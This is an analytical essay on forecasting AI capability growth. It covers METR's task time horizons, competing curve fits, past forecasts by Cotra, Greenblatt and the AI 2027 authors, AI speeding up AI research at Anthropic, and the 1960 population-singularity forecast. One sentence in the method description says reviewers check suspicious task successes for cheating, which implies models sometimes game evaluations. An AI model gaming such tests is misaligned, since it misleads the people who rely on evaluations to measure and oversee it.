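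On this account, the speed-up was a one-off gain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would leave time horizons about ten times higher than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. Growth would then continue from there at the old rate. One reader thought the slowdown was already visible in time horizons at an 80% success rate, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. According to the post, the slowdown was less certain, and progress might accelerate instead if AI tools became useful enough to speed up research inside the companies.

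Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar earlier expectation, that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, and replaces it with a forecast of much faster progress.

Good evidence supports part of the causal story. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no clear acceleration on a test that companies had not focused this training on, but the test had too little early data to rule one out.

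The predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed check, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half. The prediction implied a rate below that of that earlier period, which was already the fast one.

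The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also rests largely on tasks with clear answers. Even so, every figure in that range is faster than the earlier pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports rapid improvement in publicly available models.

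METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance with research. If that is right, reinforcement learning may have had little room left to scale, much as predicted, while AI assistance replaced it as a driver of progress. METR's explanation also counts against using a fixed ratio between compute and capability, as Whitfill and colleagues do, for forecasts of a year or two.

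The prediction also covered 2027, so it could still come true. But it concerned a broad measure of capability, and the post had already named a plausible replacement driver. The prediction justified giving more weight to slower growth in a forecast for 2026, but not making the slowdown the default.

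## Which curve fits AI capability, and how forecasts from it have fared

Most arguments about whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up rely on METR's time horizon. METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve, whereas the price of a solar panel can be read directly. It then fits a second curve to the time horizons to get the trend. People who do either step differently can end up with very different forecasts.

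### How METR computes a time horizon

The method, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has five steps.

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
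3. It connects an AI model to software tools and has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. It plots the time horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a log scale and fits a straight line.

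The curve in step 4 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its time horizon at an 80% success rate is therefore 30 minutes. If $\beta$ were 0.5, it would be only seven and a half minutes.

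The horizontal axis of this logistic curve is task length (on a log scale) rather than calendar date, so using the curve doesn't assume that AI progress will level off.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% time horizon. METR first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

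### Seven months, then about four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from a few seconds to about an hour. A straight line on a log scale explained 98% of the variation. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line on a linear scale, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

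By January 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR revised the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the original and revised sets.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
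| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest any model from before 2023, which helps explain why the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same. The doubling times for more recent periods fell by about a fifth, although the original and revised estimates cover mostly the same models. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

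The doubling time seems less sensitive than the time horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A consistent error multiplies every task length by the same number, which moves the whole trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

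In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still do worse than people on work that requires judgement. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the January figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024.

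The trend has therefore remained exponential, but its rate has changed. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of just under an hour. Doubling every seven months from there gives seven or eight hours by late November 2026, about a fifth of a 40-hour working week. The alternatives would have been far less accurate. Adding about 48 minutes a year, the previous year's gain, gives a little over two hours, and assuming no change gives less than one.

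That is decent evidence for choosing an exponential over a straight line or no change as the default, but much weaker evidence for any particular doubling time. A forecast in March 2025 that time horizons would double at least every seven months was right, but a plan that assumed exactly seven months would have been too low by a factor of five in less than two years.

Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from using task length as the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute ones, and the best models' time horizons passed through roughly that range between 2023 and late 2024. This can't explain why time horizons kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

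### METR's case against a logistic curve

METR does not fit an S-curve to the trend because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and because a small change in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when the data cover only the early part of the curve.

The second reason is a good one, and Wagenvoort's simulations of early S-curve fits support it. But it is a reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, not a reason to think there is no ceiling nearby. METR also calls the logistic curve a "poor fit", which is too strong, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling must fit almost as well as the exponential. METR's case for the exponential therefore depends on there being no visible slowdown.

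### The S-curve that bent in June 2025

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania disputed even that. METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. On this reading, growth had already started to slow.

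METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve's value in June must have been close to these estimates, so its ceiling, which is twice that value, is around three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues compared this S-curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a more complicated model that treats an AI's basic ability and its reasoning as separate components. They measured the average squared gap between each curve and METR's time horizons. The last column shows the square root of that average, which is a typical miss in minutes.

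| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve comes out clearly ahead in this table mostly because every curve is scored on raw minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms.

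### What happens when the fit uses raw minutes

Suppose a curve predicts a time horizon of 1.1 minutes for the original GPT-4, about a fifth of METR's original estimate of 5.4 minutes. The same curve predicts 190 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 10% above the estimate of 173.

| Prediction | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 1.1 instead of 5.4 | 18 | 2.5 |
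| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 190 instead of 173 | 289 | 0.009 |

When errors are squared, the 10% miss counts about 16 times as much as the fivefold one in raw minutes, but the fivefold miss counts nearly 300 times as much in logs. A program that minimises squared errors in minutes will therefore match the last few models closely and give the rest little weight. The four latest of the 15 models, all released between April and November 2025, account for roughly nine tenths of the sum of the squared time horizons.

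The best-fitting S-curve has an inflection point in June 2025 and a ceiling of three and a half hours, so it has to rise steeply to match the models of early 2025. Traced backwards at the same rate, it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of less than a minute in March 2023. That estimate is much less accurate than the one from METR's line, but on the raw scale the miss adds almost nothing to the S-curve's total error.

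Fitting a curve in minutes gives more weight to the latest models than to early ones such as GPT-2. That might be reasonable for someone who wants to know how many hours of work AI can do, but the latest models also have the largest errors in minutes. METR's original 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that passes within five minutes of estimates this uncertain is mostly fitting noise, so its small error is hardly evidence that growth has slowed. The uncertainty is closer to a constant percentage, which is a good reason to fit the logarithms of the estimates instead.

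Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the comparison is unfair because the curves minimise different kinds of error and have different numbers of parameters. They also say they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

### What the next models scored

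A new model soon scored above the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and in December 2025 METR estimated its time horizon at 4.8 hours on the original tasks. The interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so the estimate didn't settle whether the ceiling was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6's result was harder to reconcile with the paper's ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for the model's time horizon. This estimate used the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about 5.4 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a working week.

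The S-curve failed as a forecast because it placed the inflection point near the end of the data and the ceiling not far above the latest value. Early S-curve fits to solar power and consumer products failed for much the same reason. This failure doesn't prove that growth is exponential. It also doesn't refute the modest claim that Ge and colleagues used the curve to illustrate, which was that the data available in February 2026 could not rule out a slowdown.

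### Basic ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues' two-component model deserves more attention than the single S-curve because it includes a reason for growth to slow. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a language model can already do:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d) \, \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is basic ability, $r$ is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each component contributes. In the preferred version, $b$ and $r$ are both S-curves. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and June 2026 for reasoning ability.

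On this account, basic ability levelled off and reasoning arrived in time to keep the total rising. They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which overall capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}},$$

where $x$ is time, $k$ is the number of components and $\alpha$ is the gap between inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last one.

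To see what happens in between, take the logarithm and differentiate. The growth rate of $f$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}\right),$$

which starts at about $k$ and falls by about 1 as each component levels off. With three components, growth runs at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, then close to 0. In this simplified version, the growth rate can never rise. AI time horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the theorem doesn't describe what happened, unless someone adds a new component partway through. The fitted model does this by switching reasoning on with the first reasoning models.

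This makes the model useful for stating the disagreement. Ge and colleagues think exponential growth will continue only if somebody makes another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and say we can't tell from a curve whether anyone will. That seems right. Stacked S-curves have the same problem, since the trend depends on a next generation of technology that isn't in the existing data.

The two-component model did better than the single S-curve, but its forecast was still much too low. It stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, when that trend gives about five hours, and then began to level off. Reasoning had only just passed the halfway point of its S-curve by then, so if basic ability had almost stopped growing, the plateau would be no higher than about ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably exceeded ten hours in February, before the predicted slowdown.

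### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

A fairer way to compare curves is to score them on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability.

The first measure was the time horizon on a log scale, and the second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third combined several mathematics tests into one score. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

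Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line;
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others;
- a straight line that may have one break;
- five curves that get steeper over time, from one that steepens very gradually to a hyperbolic curve.

The time horizon is on a log scale, so a straight line means exponential growth and the five steepening curves mean superexponential growth.

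For each measure, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data (up to January 2024 for time horizons) and checked the curve's predictions against later data. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also removed parts of the data and checked whether the ranking changed, to see whether the best result was due to chance.

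Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

The size of the jump is visible in the ECI, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gaining those 20 points would take more than three years at the pace of models without reasoning (about 6 points a year) and 17 months at the pace of reasoning models (about 14 points a year). But GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the arrival of reasoning added a jump on top of the faster pace.

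The contest is much better evidence than a comparison of fits to past data, but it is a limited guide to forecasting. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not work out a precise growth rate. None of the eight was an S-curve. A line with a break could have become flatter, but the contest mainly tested whether progress had sped up and by how much.

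The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so a forecaster in the middle of that year had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and no way to know that the data should be split there. The two lines describe the trend break of 2024 well, but they can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

### A jump or a steeper slope

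When a new model lands well above the trend, forecasters have to decide whether it is a one-off jump or the start of a steeper slope. Early on, these can look the same. Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every seven months. After another seven months, it will be four times its starting value whether it doubles at once and then resumes its old pace or starts doubling every three and a half months. After 21 months, it will have grown 16-fold with the one-off jump and 64-fold with the steeper slope.

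Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced this choice in August 2025. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that in early 2025 there had seemed to be good arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and several were finishing training runs much larger than GPT-4's.

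GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of just over two hours. METR later revised this up to about three and a half hours, still less than half of what had seemed plausible. Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. But the data also seemed consistent with a single jump when o3 was released in April, followed by growth at close to the old rate.

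Greenblatt therefore lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would bring time horizons to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

This turned out to be an overcorrection. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every 170 days gives about 16 hours by late November 2026 if we start from the original figure, and about 24 if we start from the revised one. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, well above both. At the latest rate, it would take less than four months to double again, reaching two working weeks in early 2027 instead of early 2028.

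One of the more cautious forecasts by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, could still turn out to be right, though. He gave only about a 25% chance that AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days on average. Most recently, they have been doubling about every 110 days, which is still too slow.

Greenblatt was therefore wrong in both directions within two years, first overestimating the chance of very fast progress and then expecting too little. Both errors were about the rate, since all the forecasts assumed exponential growth. Greenblatt seems to have underestimated the speed-up again in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold that year, and many people at METR had not expected much acceleration either. METR's own estimate for Anthropic was about twofold.

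The same choice between a jump and a slope came up in that investigation. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models made this hard to argue because they continued along the steeper line, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Outside forecasters usually don't see such models until months later, if at all, so they have less data for telling a jump from a new slope.

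### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. This forecast is a good test because it includes a date and a range.

The table shows what simple extrapolation would have given for 31 December 2026, starting from the late November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder at the time. The results depend on which years the forecaster used to estimate the doubling time. The original estimates were available on the day of the forecast, and METR published the revised ones two weeks later.

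| Years used for the doubling time | Original estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Every number in the table is based on exponential growth from the same model over the same 13 months or so, but the highest is six times the lowest. Cotra's median was close to the long-run trend.

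Cotra, who by then worked at METR, abandoned the forecast after METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

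GPT-6 Astra's time horizon in November was about 40 hours, above the median of Cotra's original forecast and around its 80th percentile. On that evidence, the revised guess was too high by a factor of at least two and a half, although a better model could narrow the gap before the year ends. So far the original forecast has been somewhat closer than the revision, which is surprising because it seemed to be refuted so quickly.

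The comparison is rough for two reasons. METR changed its tasks again between the forecast and the outcome, and the previous change had moved some estimates by more than half. Time horizons are also hard to measure when models can do almost every task. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For several months, nobody could tell with much confidence whether Cotra's revised forecast was on course.

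Todd found that splitting the difference between the old trend and the new one had produced forecasts that were too low, but here it would have come close to the outcome so far. The slowest and fastest extrapolations available on 14 January were 20 and 62 hours, and their geometric mean, which suits a log scale, is about 35 hours. One case doesn't show that averaging is the best rule, but it suggests that a forecaster shouldn't discard the longer record after one surprising model, or rely on it alone when several models in a row have exceeded it.

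The misses also suggest that a forecast extending the time-horizon trend by one year should allow for an error of at least a factor of two or three in either direction, and that longer forecasts should allow for more. Over roughly a year, Cotra's and Greenblatt's central forecasts from 2025 and 2026 were off by factors of about 1.6 to 2.6, some too high and some too low. METR's seven-month trend was off by a factor of about five after 21 months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of three would still move the forecast date by less than six months.

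## Whether to extrapolate acceleration as well

METR's original trend, Greenblatt's forecast and Cotra's first forecast were all based on AI time horizons doubling at a fixed pace, and so far all three have been too low. The doubling time has shrunk from about seven months to under four. One could extrapolate that change too, by assuming that each doubling will take less time than the last.

Assuming that growth will keep accelerating is separate from assuming that the growth rate will hold, and much stronger. Something has to keep pushing the rate up, whereas a rate can hold if the causes of growth just carry on as they are.

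### Infinitely many doublings in forty months

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots + 4(0.9)^{n-1} = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

The total stays below 40 months however large $n$ is. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve reaches infinity at month 40. This is called finite-time divergence, and the date when it happens is a singularity.

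The table shows how much a quantity grows if its first doubling takes 4 months.

| | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 8× | 9× | 10× | 17× |
| After 24 months | 64× | 124× | 415× | Already infinite |
| After 36 months | 512× | 3,200× | 3.8 million× | Already infinite |
| Infinite after | Never | 80 months | 40 months | 20 months |

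After one year, the first three columns are so close that measurement error could hide the difference, but after three years they differ by a factor of thousands.

Growth can accelerate forever and still be finite at every date, as in the superexponential formula $a \cdot 2^{t/T + ct^2}$. It reaches infinity at a finite date if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, which happens in the equation $dy/dt = ry^p$ when $p$ is above 1. A 10% reduction per doubling corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.15.

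### A world population due to become infinite in 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, made the best-known forecast of this kind. It predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed, if it kept to the growth pattern of the previous two thousand years.

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois. He and his colleagues started from ordinary exponential growth, in which births and deaths are both proportional to the number of people $N$. They then let the growth rate rise with $N$, on the grounds that people cooperate, so a larger population can develop more technology and support more people. This gives

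$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}, \qquad N = \frac{C}{(t_0 - t)^k},$$

where $t$ is the year, $t_0$ is the year of the singularity, and $a_0$, $C$ and $k$ are constants. The best fit had $C = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$, $t_0 = 2026.87$ and $k = 0.99$. With $k$ so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms calls the model "surprisingly accurate" and notes that it matched 24 population estimates, from the start of the Christian era to 1958, with very few parameters. The exact day, von Foerster's 115th birthday, was mostly a joke, since the equations could fix the date only to within several years.

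The table compares the formula with modern population estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |
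| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

For more than thirty years, the forecast looked too low. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The population fell below the predicted curve soon afterwards.

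But the acceleration had ended long before. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper. The population stayed above the curve for about another 25 years only because it had started ahead of it. The growth rate is therefore a better check on an accelerating forecast than the level, which can stay on schedule for decades after the acceleration has stopped.

More people did produce more technology, and technology did make it possible to feed more people. But the feedback broke down because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated the link between the ability to feed more people and population growth as fixed.

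*End of the world in 2026?* shows that the data also fit a singularity around 2100 reasonably well, with $k$ at 1.17. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko rechecked the claim that growth had been hyperbolic for two thousand years, using estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. He found that growth was at first very slow and roughly exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending that hyperbola gives a singularity in 2030.

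A plain exponential would have been much more accurate, since extending the 1965 growth rate to today gives a figure only about a third too high.

### When AI research speeds up AI research

The argument for acceleration in AI has the same structure. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, so AI's contribution to AI research is no longer hypothetical.

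But a feedback loop can exist without causing acceleration. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms and $R$ the effective amount of research. With $R$ in place of experiment compute, Whitfill and colleagues' equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda},$$

where $\beta$ again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ how much extra research helps. If AI does the research and better algorithms make it more productive, so that $R$ grows as $A^s$, then

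$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1 - \beta + \lambda s}.$$

Growth accelerates only if $\lambda s$ is greater than $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda s$ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If $\lambda s$ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% more time, even though AI is still speeding up research. Nobody outside the companies knows these numbers well enough to say which case applies. The numbers could also change, as the link between wealth and family size did. This could happen, for example, if researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

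### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when AI would match the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow superexponentially, not counting any speed-up from automated research. In that case, each doubling in the model took 10% less time than the last.

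Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why many people expect acceleration. An AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months, so the later doublings should be easier. An infinite time horizon is also less absurd than an infinite population. If an AI could do tasks of any length as well as a human expert, its time horizon would be infinite by definition, although its abilities would be finite.

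That is a good argument for expecting time horizons to shoot up at some point. But it gives little indication of when that will start and no reason why the reduction should be 10% per doubling, and the date of the singularity depends on that figure.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, much of which concerned the superexponential curve. On such a curve, the starting point hardly matters. If the first doubling takes 4 months, going from a one-hour time horizon to one working month (167 hours) takes about 22 months. Starting from a one-second horizon, which is 3,600 times shorter, takes 35 months, only 13 months longer. On an ordinary exponential with the same doubling time, the difference would be 47 months. The superexponential forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on what AI can do today.

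*The practical value of flawed models*, a forecaster's largely sympathetic response to titotal, says that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the simulation, because the assumption looked suspicious.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed with some of it and promised changes. In the fuller *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters conceded a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the problems made the model bad. They also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that it shows readers where the dates come from and gives critics something to improve.

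They are right that publishing the model was useful, because titotal could not have found the problems otherwise. But the superexponential curve was a judgement about the future written as a formula. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves didn't establish it either, since straight lines did at least as well as the steepening curves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published much better evidence on the feedback, in an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic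 apart from free use of its models for the work.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw "signs of life".

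There are several reasons for caution. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of difficult questions.

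The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public scores support the claim that progress has sped up, but a forecaster would need the redacted material to judge whether it will keep speeding up.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the factor was about 2 in both the summer and October, progress had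 become fast but was not getting faster. This is weak evidence, though, because the two figures may not measure the same thing.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up matters more than it sounds.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If each used to account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double.
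2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement depends on the square root of the researchers' speed, so tripling it takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, the required speed-up is higher, perhaps tenfold.

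Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. But self-reports are unreliable, and other evidence is less precise. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is of equal quality, coding agents must therefore have made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

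Cotra's third step is also a reason to doubt that acceleration will continue on its own. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to hold progress at twice its old pace. Cotra thinks better AI could well provide this growing speedup, and that if the feedback simply continued, it would produce superintelligence within a year.

More computing power for experiments may explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. In the model Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

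$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Tripling the pace through labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute also triples, three times as much labour is enough. On this account, AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain. But the split between AI and compute matters for a forecast because a company can't take compute from other uses indefinitely, and the world's supply of chips limits how much it can buy.

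### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

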